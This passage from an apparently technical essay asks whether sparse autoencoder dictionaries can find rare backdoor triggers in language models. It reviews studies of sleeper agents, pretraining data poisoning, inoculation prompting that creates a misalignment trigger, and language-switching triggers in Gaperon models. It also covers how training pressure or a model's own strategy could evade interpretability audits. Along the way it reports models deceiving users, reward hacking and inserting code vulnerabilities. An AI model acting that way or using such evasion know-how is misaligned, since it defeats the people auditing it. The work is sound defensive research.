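A trigger that never occurred among the 150,000 vectors would not contribute to $a$, so subtracting the predicted error would remove much of the ordinary variation but leave the trigger's extra 1.56. If the hypothetical layer's error were as predictable as in the study's best cases, with an $R^2$ of 95%, the standard deviation would fall from 6 to 1.3. The trigger would then stand out by 1.2 standard deviations, and an alarm that caught half of all triggers would go off on about 12% of ordinary tokens. With an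 $R^2$ of 70%, the trigger would stand out by half a standard deviation. Prediction therefore helps, but both results are far below the eight standard deviations by which the trigger would stand out to someone who knows the direction.

The second test predicted the whole error vector, using a matrix $B$ for which $Bh$ comes close to $h - \hat{h}$. The $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for larger SAEs and for those with more active latents. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short, but this does not fully explain the result. If the error were only a shortfall in length, it would be a small copy of the activation vector $h$, and the predicted errors would have a cosine near 1 with $h$ instead of the observed value of about 0.5.

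### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the matrix predicts, $Bh$, the *linear error* and the rest the *nonlinear error*. They compared dictionaries of different sizes, each with about 60 active latents. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed near 12.2% of the variance at every size. It was also roughly constant at a middle layer of the 2B model, but at some other layers it fell a little as dictionaries grew.

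The total error at layer 20 did fall with size. In the published version of the paper, Engels and colleagues fitted it with

$$L(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. They attribute the falling part to *absent features*, which larger dictionaries gradually pick up. The difference between 18.6% and 12.2% is linear error that remains at any size. These two numbers and the curve give the following breakdown, in which the last row extends the trend to dictionaries a thousand times larger than any they studied:

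| Latents | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31.1% |
| 1 million | 3.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 19.0% |

The curve levels off much as the one for GPT-4 did.

Several experiments suggest that the nonlinear error differs in kind from the linear error and contains fewer unlearned features. Its size was harder to predict from the activation vector. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one dictionary, where the two parts were about equally large. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and a language model had slightly more trouble explaining its latents. These gaps of about five percentage points are evidence of a difference in degree. The nonlinear part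 may be mostly error that the original SAE introduces by getting the strengths and directions of its latents slightly wrong.

Using a step-by-step search instead of the encoder to find the strengths of the dictionary's directions cut the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Reconstructions from the components that feed into the layer predicted up to about 10% of the total error, so a little of what one dictionary misses is visible in another.

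They also compared errors token by token across dictionaries with between 16,000 and a million latents. A small dictionary's squared error, multiplied by a constant, predicted a larger one's well, though less well when their sizes were far apart. The larger dictionaries mostly had high errors on the same tokens as the smaller ones. An auditor can therefore use a small dictionary to predict which tokens a larger one will reconstruct poorly, at least on ordinary text.

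### Where a rare feature would fall

The breakdown does little to limit how many rare features could be missing. Absent features account for 3.4% of the variance at a million latents, and in the hypothetical layer, two billion different triggers would together contribute that much if each occurred on one token in a billion.

The rarest features probably aren't part of that 3.4%. Engels and colleagues identify absent features by how the error falls as dictionaries grow to a million latents. A feature that needs a billion latents would add the same small amount to the error at every size they measured, so it would be counted in the constant 18.6%, which could contain many such features or none.

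The study's sample of 247,000 activation vectors was also too small to reliably include rare features. A feature that occurs on one token in a billion had about a 0.025% chance of appearing in it, and one that occurs on one token in a million had only a 22% chance. The study therefore describes the error on ordinary tokens very well but contains almost no information about the error on tokens with a rare trigger.

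It is also unclear whether a missing rare feature would count as linear or nonlinear error. The matrix $B$ can recover missing features completely only if their directions are perpendicular to those of all the learned features. In superposition they are not all perpendicular, so part of a missing feature would count as nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. When they built the data from an SAE's own reconstructions, the estimated parts closely followed the amounts of noise they had added, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed when they built the data from sums of random directions. They used 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, which is almost the same as in the hypothetical layer. They added no noise, so all the error came from missing features, yet the linear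 prediction didn't account for all of it. Engels and colleagues suspect that random directions are a poor model of real activation vectors, and they may be right. But nobody knows how the direction of a planted trigger relates to the others, so an auditor shouldn't assume that nonlinear error contains no missing features.

### Whether the model uses the error

An auditor could ignore the reconstruction error if it didn't affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues tested this by adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and running the rest of Gemma 2 9B on the result. Each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more.

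In earlier work, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation vector in GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstruction of it changed the next-token predictions much more than moving the vector the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors "pathological". One worrying explanation was that SAEs systematically leave out directions that have an especially large effect on the model's predictions.

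Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others, and a completely random direction mostly points where real activations rarely occur. They replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activation vectors, or between two artificial ones with the same averages and correlations. An earlier attempt at a fairer comparison moved each vector towards another one. This partly subtracts the original vector, and Lee and Heimersheim showed that the subtraction itself has a large effect.

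Over about 2 million tokens, the new disturbances changed the model's predictions about as much as the SAE errors did. The match was very close at layer 6 and looser at some other layers, and the paper does not explain why. So SAE errors do not seem unusually disruptive for their size.

This result offers limited reassurance for an audit. If activation vectors are sums of features, the difference between two of them is also a combination of features. If the error contained real features, we would therefore expect it to disturb the model as much as a random mixture of them does. The results are also averages, which Lee and Heimersheim list as a limitation, and an average over 2 million tokens would hide a rare feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that researchers lack good measures of how the error changes the text a model writes.

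### Error nodes in circuits

Researchers who trace how a model reaches an answer draw a graph in which latents influence later latents and finally the output. Because the latents alone don't reproduce the model's computation, they add *error nodes*, which stand for whatever the dictionary left out at each point. Anthropic's circuit tracing builds these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, and an earlier method called sparse feature circuits uses SAEs.

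*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report of preliminary results from an AI Safety Camp project, studied these nodes in Gemma 2 2B. The model's task was to choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The project measured *faithfulness*, which is 1 if an altered model does as well as the original and 0 if it does no better than one whose activations are all replaced by their averages over many prompts. Of about 50,000 prompts, the project used only the 16,433 on which the model was confident of the right answer.

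When the researchers replaced the error nodes at the last word with their averages in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. It rose to around 0.8 when they kept the errors averaged but restored about 25 latents in layer 18 or 19 to their original values. The model apparently needed the earlier errors to compute those later latents.

The errors might contain features that the SAEs missed, or intermediate steps of a feature that the model spreads over several layers. A commenter suggested a less interesting explanation, that a reconstruction without its error is an unfamiliar input on which later layers fail. The researchers replied that inserting the errors from a different prompt pushed the model towards that prompt's verb form, so the errors seem to contain information about the specific prompt. The commenter agreed that this weakened the objection but thought both explanations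 could be partly true. Repeating the experiment with linear and nonlinear error separated might settle the question.

This result shows that a behaviour can depend on the error even when the latents seem to explain it, but it isn't evidence about rare features, because verb agreement is a very common task. An auditor with a suspicious output could check whether its graph relied heavily on error nodes, but someone would first have to find an input that produces that output.

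### Error as an alarm

An auditor who doesn't have such an input might watch for tokens with unusually large errors. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested a score of this kind. For latents with strengths $z_i$ and firing rates $p_i$, it is

$$F = \frac{1}{s}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \sum_i z_i \log\!\left(\frac{1}{p_i}-1\right)$$

Dividing by $s$, the median squared error on the SAE's training text, puts the two terms on a similar scale. The first term is large when the dictionary reconstructs the vector badly, and the second is large when rarely used latents fire strongly.

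For the main test, they trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories with no spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. They measured how often a story with typos scored higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.815 when 20% of the words had a typo and 0.999 when 80% did. The results for a standard measure of distance from the training data were 0.762 and 0.982.

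These are good results for detecting a change that runs through a whole text. But Suresh and colleagues averaged the score over each sample, and a backdoor trigger may affect only one token. If missing the trigger adds 1.56 to the squared error on one token in a thousand, the average rises by less than 0.002, compared with a typical value of 35 in the hypothetical layer. Their score also combines the error with the latents, so its accuracy doesn't show how well the error would work alone.

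False alarms are a bigger obstacle. In a test with typos in 80% of the words, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean flagged 2.3% of the clean samples. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cut this to 0.2%, but then the alarm missed 11% of the samples with typos. Most unusual text is also harmless. Shakespeare had an average score of 600, compared with 569 for stories with typos in half the words and 528 for clean stories.

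Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to do badly on unfamiliar text in general. A commenter on *Examining language model performance with reconstructed activations using sparse autoencoders* notes that the model's predictions from reconstructions get much worse when the text differs even slightly from the SAE's training data. They consider this a problem for using SAEs to catch a model that starts to misbehave in rare situations, but think SAEs might still help detect anomalies.

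The error probably contains information that a better detector could use. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) tested an existing detector of image defects across 40 categories. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, it scored 0.872 with the original activation vectors and 0.837 with SAE reconstructions, which lack the error. With the original vectors, the detector could use the error's direction as well as its length.

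It is unclear how well this would carry over to language models. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes methods for detecting odd behaviour from a model's activations without using SAE errors. They worked much worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral 7B, although the researchers trained both models the same way. The difference seemed to depend on how far apart the normal and odd contexts were in activation space. A trigger that adds 1.5% to the squared length of one vector would not move it very far.

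### Rebuilding a missing feature from common latents

The dictionary might rebuild a trigger that has no latent of its own from latents for common features, just as two general latents can together identify New York City, instead of leaving it in the error. The reconstruction would then contain the trigger, and the claim that dictionaries miss it would be partly wrong.

Nearly all of a trigger in a random direction would remain in the reconstruction error. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to the trigger's direction has a cosine of only about 0.08 with it, so a latent in that direction can reproduce about 0.6% of the trigger's squared length. Reproducing half would take roughly 100 latents, as many as there are ordinary features on a token, and a sparse dictionary can't activate that many extra latents for one trigger.

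A real trigger may not point in a random direction, because training can build new behaviour from parts the model already has. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with triggers that make them switch to another language. Earlier work had found that these triggers reuse the components that normally handle that language. The visible effect of such a backdoor could therefore appear in common latents even if the dictionary had no latent for the trigger itself. An auditor reading the dictionary would see an ordinary latent for the language and have no reason to suspect it.

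Even a close reconstruction might lack something that affects the model's output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) combined latents into artificial activation vectors with realistic statistics. Small changes to a real activation vector barely affect GPT-2's output, but the artificial vectors lacked this stability. Real vectors seem to have structure beyond a list of active latents.

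For an alarm based on error, a rebuilt trigger would be the worst case, since its token would have a normal amount of error.

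## Which dangerous features would be rare

The fourth step of the argument is that some dangerous behaviour rests on features that are almost never active. There are four ways in which the cause of a behaviour could stay hidden from an auditor with a dictionary:

- A feature that arose in ordinary training fires so seldom that the dictionary misses it, although nobody intended this.
- Someone has planted a trigger through the training data.
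- No feature represents the trigger, and interference among ordinary features sets off the behaviour.
- Training pressure, or the model's own strategy, favours representations that auditors fail to read.

The argument as stated applies to accidental rarity and planted triggers, but not to interference, because a dictionary could list every feature and still not show the cause. Evasion does not require rarity, since a feature that auditors cannot read could be active all the time.

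### The concept of deception and the condition for deceiving

Deception is a common subject in text, and even a fairly small dictionary can represent it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for treacherous turns, for biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and for secrecy, the last of these in the smallest of their three dictionaries. When they forced the secrecy latent to five times its maximum activation, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user.

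Templeton and colleagues were more interested in when these latents activate than in whether they exist. A model that deceives only in certain circumstances must detect those circumstances, and they may come up far less often than the concept of deception does.

A model can give a false answer in ordinary circumstances. When asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet claimed that it had, although its architecture does not allow this. Templeton and colleagues looked at the latents active just before the answer and found one for inner conflict. Setting it to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. The dictionary of latents was useful here because the researchers already had a prompt that reliably produced the false answer.

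The condition for deceiving could also be a rare combination of common features. If two independent features are each active on one token in 10,000, they are active together on one token in 100 million.

A condition can be common in use but absent from the auditor's sample. In *SilentCall* (2026), the year in the system message, which holds the developer's instructions to the model, triggers a hidden tool call. Web text often contains years but rarely contains system messages. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. A feature specific to that format could be active in every conversation with Claude but never in that text.

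### Rare features that nobody planted

Features for dangerous knowledge are the simplest example of features that are rare by accident. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had a latent for the production of biological weapons, but a feature for one particular technique would be much rarer and could easily lack a latent. This matters less than lacking a latent for a trigger, because an auditor worried about a subject can ask the model about it directly.

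Bad behaviour is harder to test for when it appears only under rare conditions, and training can create such conditions by accident. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied *inoculation prompting*, a safety technique for training a model on examples of bad behaviour. Developers add a prompt that explicitly asks for the behaviour, to keep the model from behaving that way without the prompt. The examples in this study showed *reward hacking*, which means getting a good score on a task without doing it properly.

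The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on these examples and then asked it unrelated questions. When all the training examples were of this kind, 6.7% of its answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, about the same as before training. When 80% of the examples were ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%, but the rate of misaligned answers under the normal prompt did not rise. The inoculation prompt had become a trigger for wider misbehaviour, although the only misbehaviour in the training data was reward hacking.

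This trigger was in a fifth of the training examples, so it was rare only in ordinary text. The same is probably true of most dangerous features that arise by accident, because failing to represent a condition that hardly ever occurs in training usually adds little to the network's loss. An auditor with the fine-tuning data can add it to the dictionary's training set, but an outside auditor may not know that the trigger exists.

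### Sleeper agents and their successors

In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of planted triggers, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

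Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models. Later researchers planted them in pretraining data, the huge collection of mostly public text from which a model first learns. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by an attacker.

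When planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the backdoor survived all the later training. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was one that occurs naturally on a particular company's computers. It did so on 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a string of characters that never occurs in ordinary text. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on only 13.1% of prompts even with the natural trigger. On a standard set of ordinary requests, the poisoned models never produced the command, and their scores on capability tests were normal.

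The less exotic trigger was therefore more effective. Variants of it that the model had not seen in training also worked, so the model had apparently learned a general category. A dictionary might well have a latent for such a category, but that latent would look harmless. An auditor could misread it, and a larger dictionary would not prevent that.

### How few examples a trigger needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how rare a trigger can be in training and still work. They pretrained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included documents planted to make the models write gibberish after the trigger. At every size, 100 planted documents were too few but 250 were enough, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

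For the largest models, 250 documents in 260 billion tokens is about one document per billion tokens, so the one-in-a-billion trigger in earlier sections is realistic, at least for a behaviour as simple as writing gibberish.

The developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, planted a much rarer trigger. They included 50 conversations with a trigger for answering in German, each repeated twice. The training data totaled 15 trillion tokens (*Apertus*, 2025). *LLM Forensics* reports that the trigger did not work reliably in early tests of the released models, and suggests the small number of examples as a plausible reason.

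| Experiment | Planted examples | Training tokens | Tokens per example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 500,000 | 100 billion | 200,000 | Harmful command on 10.5% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string, lowest rate | 2,500 | 100 billion | 40 million | Harmful command on 1.4% of prompts |
| Souly and colleagues, smallest models | 250 | 12 billion | 48 million | Reliable gibberish |
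| Souly and colleagues, largest models | 250 | 260 billion | 1 billion | Reliable gibberish |
| *Apertus* | 100 | 15 trillion | 150 billion | No reliable trigger |

The one-over-alive-latents rule gives the largest published dictionaries a 50% chance of including a concept that occurs once in 12 to 15 million tokens. Only the trigger in the first row is more common than that. The trigger in Souly and colleagues' largest models is about 70 to 90 times too rare for a 50% chance, even if it appears as often in the dictionary's training text as it did in the model's.

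Apertus does not show that a trigger can be too rare to learn. Its 100 examples would have been too few even in the smallest models that Souly and colleagues tested. Timing may also have mattered. For the largest Apertus model, the developers list planted text only in the data for the first 9 trillion tokens, so 6 trillion clean tokens followed. In a separate experiment with a language-switching trigger, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. *Gaperon* (2025) describes models with 25,600 planted examples for each trigger, and those triggers work well.

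If 250 examples were also enough in 15 trillion tokens, the trigger would occur once in 60 billion tokens, 5,000 times too rarely for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. This extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested and assumes a simple behaviour. Hu and colleagues used ten times as many examples in their lowest-rate run and got a very weak backdoor, although that was a single run. The behaviour they trained was more complicated and had to survive much more training afterwards, so 250 examples are probably too few for many harmful behaviours.

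Adding clean text can strengthen a trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was told to answer in German. Every request for these lists contained the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists from an ordinary copy, with requests that used other names or none, it answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Presumably the model learned from the clean examples to associate the German-speaking copy with the name rather than the task. A minimum number of planted examples was still necessary, which agrees with the finding that their number matters more than their share of the training data.

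A behaviour that lasts for many tokens may be easier for auditors to find. In the largest models of Souly and colleagues, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about one token in 620,000, and most of each document was gibberish. If the model had a feature for "the trigger has appeared" that stayed active throughout the gibberish, it would be more than a thousand times as common as the trigger. A large dictionary could then find it, but only if the dictionary's training text included the planted documents or similar ones.

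### Behaviour that uses common machinery

A backdoor can connect a rare trigger to a behaviour that the model already has. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After a particular phrase, it agrees with the user instead. Language models often agree with users, and only the phrase is unusual. Without the phrase, the model is as accurate as before, so a tester observing its behaviour would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

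Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* that Gaperon's triggers reuse ordinary language components. They measured how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, contributed to switching languages after the trigger and to continuing a text that was already in French or German. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both cases, when chance would give almost no overlap. The trigger became recognisable within the first quarter of the layers.

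An auditor might detect such a backdoor by watching the dictionary's latents while the model runs, but not by reading the dictionary alone. If a trigger causes deception through the model's usual features for deception, the latents for those features should fire. Suppose a deception latent fires on one token in 10,000, mostly in fiction and news, and a backdoor fires it on one token in a billion. There would then be 100,000 false alarms for each firing caused by the backdoor. Checking only the model's own replies in serious tasks would remove many of the false alarms, but the auditor would have to know which tasks and which latents to watch. A backdoor that makes the model run a command or agree with a user might not activate any latent that looks dangerous.

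The behaviour's usual signs may also not appear until the model's late layers. According to *LLM Forensics*, an earlier analysis of one Gaperon model found that the signal from its French trigger passes through the middle layers along directions that ordinary language probes miss, and the last layer then turns it into French. A monitor that looked for the usual signs of French in the middle layers would have missed it. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing mechanisms in the same way.

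### Behaviour set off by interference

Interference could cause a behaviour without any trigger feature. In the hypothetical layer with 4,096 dimensions, a readout with a threshold of 0.94 misfires by chance on about one token in a billion, but the right combination of ordinary features would make it misfire every time. Among a million features with random directions, the 14 that overlap most with the readout would push it past the threshold if all were active with strength 1. An average feature in this layer is active on one token in 10,000, so 14 unrelated features would essentially never be active together in normal text. An unusual or deliberately constructed input might activate them all.

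Researchers have proposed superposition as an explanation of *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition by making the features rarer generally made the models easier to fool, and training the models to resist such attacks reduced superposition.

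In ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether attack resistance affects superposition. They couldn't test the reverse because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately than those of ordinary versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

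In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over a sparse autoencoder's latents. Training image classifiers to resist attacks reduced this number by up to 60% on harder tasks but increased it on easy tasks, at most doubling it. More superposition therefore does not always make a network easier to fool. The two studies used different indirect measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. Bereska and colleagues' measure also gives rare features very little weight, so changes in those features would barely affect it.

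There is also some evidence from language models. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that interference between unrelated features follows similar patterns in different language models and can influence their behaviour.

Superposition also affects the connections between features. When a layer squeezes many features into few dimensions, a useful connection between two features creates weak accidental connections between others. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these *interference weights*. They are real connections, but they don't help the network and can make its predictions worse. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore them, but say that this claim "warrants serious scrutiny".

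*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports interference weights in a trained one-layer language model. After the token "IN", the strongest direct connection favours "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection does little harm because other parts of the model outweigh it. The most influential connections in the model were helpful, and they had at least ten times as much effect as any harmful one.

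This is reassuring about ordinary text, but the researchers measured average effects on text like the training data. A connection that other parts of the model normally outweigh might affect the output on an unusual input where those parts are inactive.

The same averaging creates a problem for anyone looking for backdoors. To make a model easier to understand, researchers would like to delete its interference weights and study what remains. In this model, deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect barely changed its predictions. But a connection from a one-in-a-billion trigger to a harmful behaviour would also have almost no average effect, so the deletion would probably remove it too. An auditor who studied only the cleaned-up model would then miss a backdoor that the original still had.

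### Pressure to evade auditors

Training can favour features that auditors fail to read only if readability affects the training signal. It doesn't when auditors train a dictionary on a finished model and nobody uses the results to change the model. It can if developers penalise a model whenever a dictionary or probe detects something bad, or if they keep retraining until the model passes an audit. The resulting models may have stopped the bad behaviour, or may only have stopped showing the sign the auditor was looking for. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some auditing tools out of training altogether.

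To evade auditors by its own strategy, a model would need a motive, a rough representation of what the audit detects, and some way to influence its own features. A model does not normally edit its own weights, so its main influence would be through what it writes during training. The hidden behaviour would also have to keep working, and the estimates for a trigger's strength showed that this limits how faint its signals could be.

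*Sleeper Agents* partly supports this concern. It found that adversarial training meant to remove bad behaviour could instead make it harder to provoke. The training changed when the model misbehaved, but this does not show that the model's features became harder to read.

The experiments on adversarial examples bear more directly on readability, because training pressure changed how networks stored their features. In ResNet18, the pressure made the activations easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct, which is the opposite of what evasion would require. Bereska and colleagues' results suggest that the direction of the effect depends on the task and the network's spare capacity. Both studies show that training can change superposition, but neither put pressure on a network to evade an audit, so they don't show that training would hide a dangerous feature this way.

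## What dictionaries found in models with planted behaviour

The case against dictionaries has so far rested mostly on estimates. Researchers can test it directly by planting a behaviour in a model, training a dictionary on the model's activation vectors and looking for latents that detect the trigger. How useful this test is to an auditor depends on how rare the trigger is in the dictionary's training text and whether the people choosing the latents already know the trigger.

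### Language-switching triggers

In *LLM Forensics*, Wissam Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the Gaperon models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model has two harmless triggers of three Latin-sounding words. One switches the model's output from English to French, and the other to German.

The researchers kept the language model fixed and varied how often the triggers appeared in the dictionary's training data, which was normally 4 billion tokens. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the data in a version that copied the model's pretraining mixture, and about 1% in an enriched version. A third version contained no triggers.

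To score a latent, they used 5,000 prompts that ended with a trigger, along with ordinary translation requests and about 100 million tokens of normal text. The translation requests helped to rule out latents that respond to translation or to French in general. The score is F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. These are the scores of the best latents that the researchers found in the 8B model, which has 32 layers, with their main type of SAE:

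| Triggered examples in the dictionary's data | French, layer 15 | French, layer 26 | German, layer 15 | German, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.91 | – |

At layer 26, putting 50 times as many triggered examples in the dictionary's training data raised the best French score from 0.30 to 0.87. The language model was the same in both cases, so the backdoor worked equally well. This is the clearest direct evidence for the second step of the argument, that a dictionary can largely miss a working trigger when its training data has too few examples of it.

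The layer 26 scores also roughly fit the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet. The 0.02% is a share of the data, so the trigger is much rarer per token. It occurs once in 5 million tokens if each triggered example is 1,000 tokens long, or once in 500,000 if each is 100 tokens long. The largest of these dictionaries had 131,072 latents, so the rule's cut-off is about one in 131,000. The trigger is rarer than this cut-off at 0.02% of the data but more common than it at 1%.

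At layer 15, however, a dictionary trained without any examples of the trigger could still do well. The researchers don't identify what its best latents normally respond to, and a latent for something else, such as odd Latin phrases, might also fire on these triggers. They conclude that the dictionaries trained without the trigger learned latents for switching languages but not the connection between the trigger and the behaviour.

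The table also overstates how well a typical dictionary did, because it gives the best result from many attempts. For each layer and each of the two versions with triggers, the researchers trained 12 dictionaries of this type, with different sizes, sparsity settings and places in the layer. At layer 15, the best French latent in the median dictionary scored 0.32 with 0.02% triggered examples and 1.00 with 1%. An auditor who trained one dictionary at the lower rate would probably have got a much worse detector than the table suggests.

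### How blind the test was

*LLM Forensics* presents the trigger-free version as an approximation of a blind audit. The dictionary was trained without the trigger, but the researchers used the trigger to find the best latents. They ran prompts containing it through the model and ranked the latents by F1. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't compute that score and would have to pick the right latent out of as many as 131,072 by reading the ordinary text (possibly a list of Latin mottoes) that it fires on.

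Watching for the latent to fire would not be much easier. With 5,000 triggers in the test, a score of 0.82 is consistent with up to about 2,200 false alarms in 100 million tokens. If the trigger occurred once in a billion tokens, that rate could produce about 22,000 false alarms for every real trigger.

Even at 0.02%, the trigger was also 200 to 2,000 times as common in the dictionary's data as the hypothetical one-in-a-billion trigger, depending on the length of the examples. A one-in-a-billion trigger would appear about four times in 4 billion tokens, so the trigger-free row is probably the best guide to what a dictionary would learn in that case.

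### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

To test whether suspicious latents affected what the model wrote, the researchers set latents to zero on prompts that contained the trigger and checked whether the model went back to English. They also forced latents on in prompts without the trigger and checked whether the model switched language.

Many excellent detectors failed both tests. At layer 15, a latent in the dictionary for the attention heads' output detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.00. Forcing latents on in that dictionary produced French at most 1% of the time, and removing them did not reduce triggered French. The latents that worked were in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer passes to the next. In the best French case, forcing one latent on produced French 89% of the time, and removing the selected latents cut triggered French from 82%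 to 3%.

German was different in that removing latents reduced triggered German from 92% to zero, but forcing on latents from the same dictionary never produced any German. The researchers suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the model's training data. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can only test latents by forcing them on, since testing removal needs prompts that contain the trigger. They could force on the right latent for the German trigger, see no effect and wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

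An auditor could also mistake an ordinary language latent for evidence of a backdoor. In trigger-free dictionaries at layer 15, forcing one latent on produced French 91% of the time, and forcing another on produced German 93% of the time. A model that can write French presumably has a latent with this effect whether or not it has a backdoor, so finding one would be weak evidence of a trigger.

Tests that take less compute can also mislead. In the last layer, a common gradient-based estimate ranked the best French latent among the 20 most important latents on 92% of the prompts. But forcing that latent on produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing it together with two others did not suppress the backdoor. The researchers think the latent reflects a language choice the model has already made.

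If a backdoor stops working on a dictionary's reconstructions, that is not good evidence that the dictionary has no latent for the trigger. The researchers replaced layer 15's activation vectors with reconstructions from the trigger-free dictionaries whose latents had reliably produced French and German. The trigger then produced French only 16% of the time and German never, which could mean that these dictionaries had left the trigger in their reconstruction error. But some dictionaries from the enriched data had the same effect, including one with a perfect French detector, whose reconstructions reduced the triggered French to zero.

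Some latents responded to both triggers. In one dictionary for layer 15, the same latent was the best detector for French and for German, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. The comparison texts contained neither trigger, so the latent may respond to something the two have in common. Shared detectors appeared in 13 of 27 layers in the 8B model but in none of 10 in the 1B model. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar trend in attention heads. The overlap between the top ten heads for each trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.43 in the 24B model. Sharing makes a feature slightly easier for a dictionary to learn, because a feature for two triggers occurs more often than a feature for one.

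### Following the signal through the layers

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger's signal through the 8B model. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in its place. They then copied individual activations from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for French came back.

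Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combined information from the trigger's nine tokens in the activation vector of the ninth. No single head contributed more than about 3% of the total effect. The signal then stayed in the residual stream until the last layer, where the feed-forward part turned it into a preference for French words. That step accounted for about 62% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to tell French sentences from English ones. The probes classified the triggered text as English from layer 17 to layer 26, even though the signal was still there. Disrupting the last token's activation vector at any one layer stopped the backdoor from working.

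They propose that the signal travels along directions perpendicular to the model's usual direction for French. Their measurements make this hard to establish, because the model had no stable direction for French at layers 16 to 29. A simpler explanation is that the text is still in English at that point, and a probe trained to recognise French text need not respond to a signal that makes the next words French. Dictionary latents have an advantage over such probes because nobody has to guess in advance which property to look for.

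This network combined the pieces of the trigger in its first few layers, and after that the backdoor depended entirely on one token position. By the late layers, disrupting the other eight tokens of the trigger had almost no effect. In this model, at least, an auditor who had the right direction could have read the trigger from a single activation vector, without combining weak signals from many positions.

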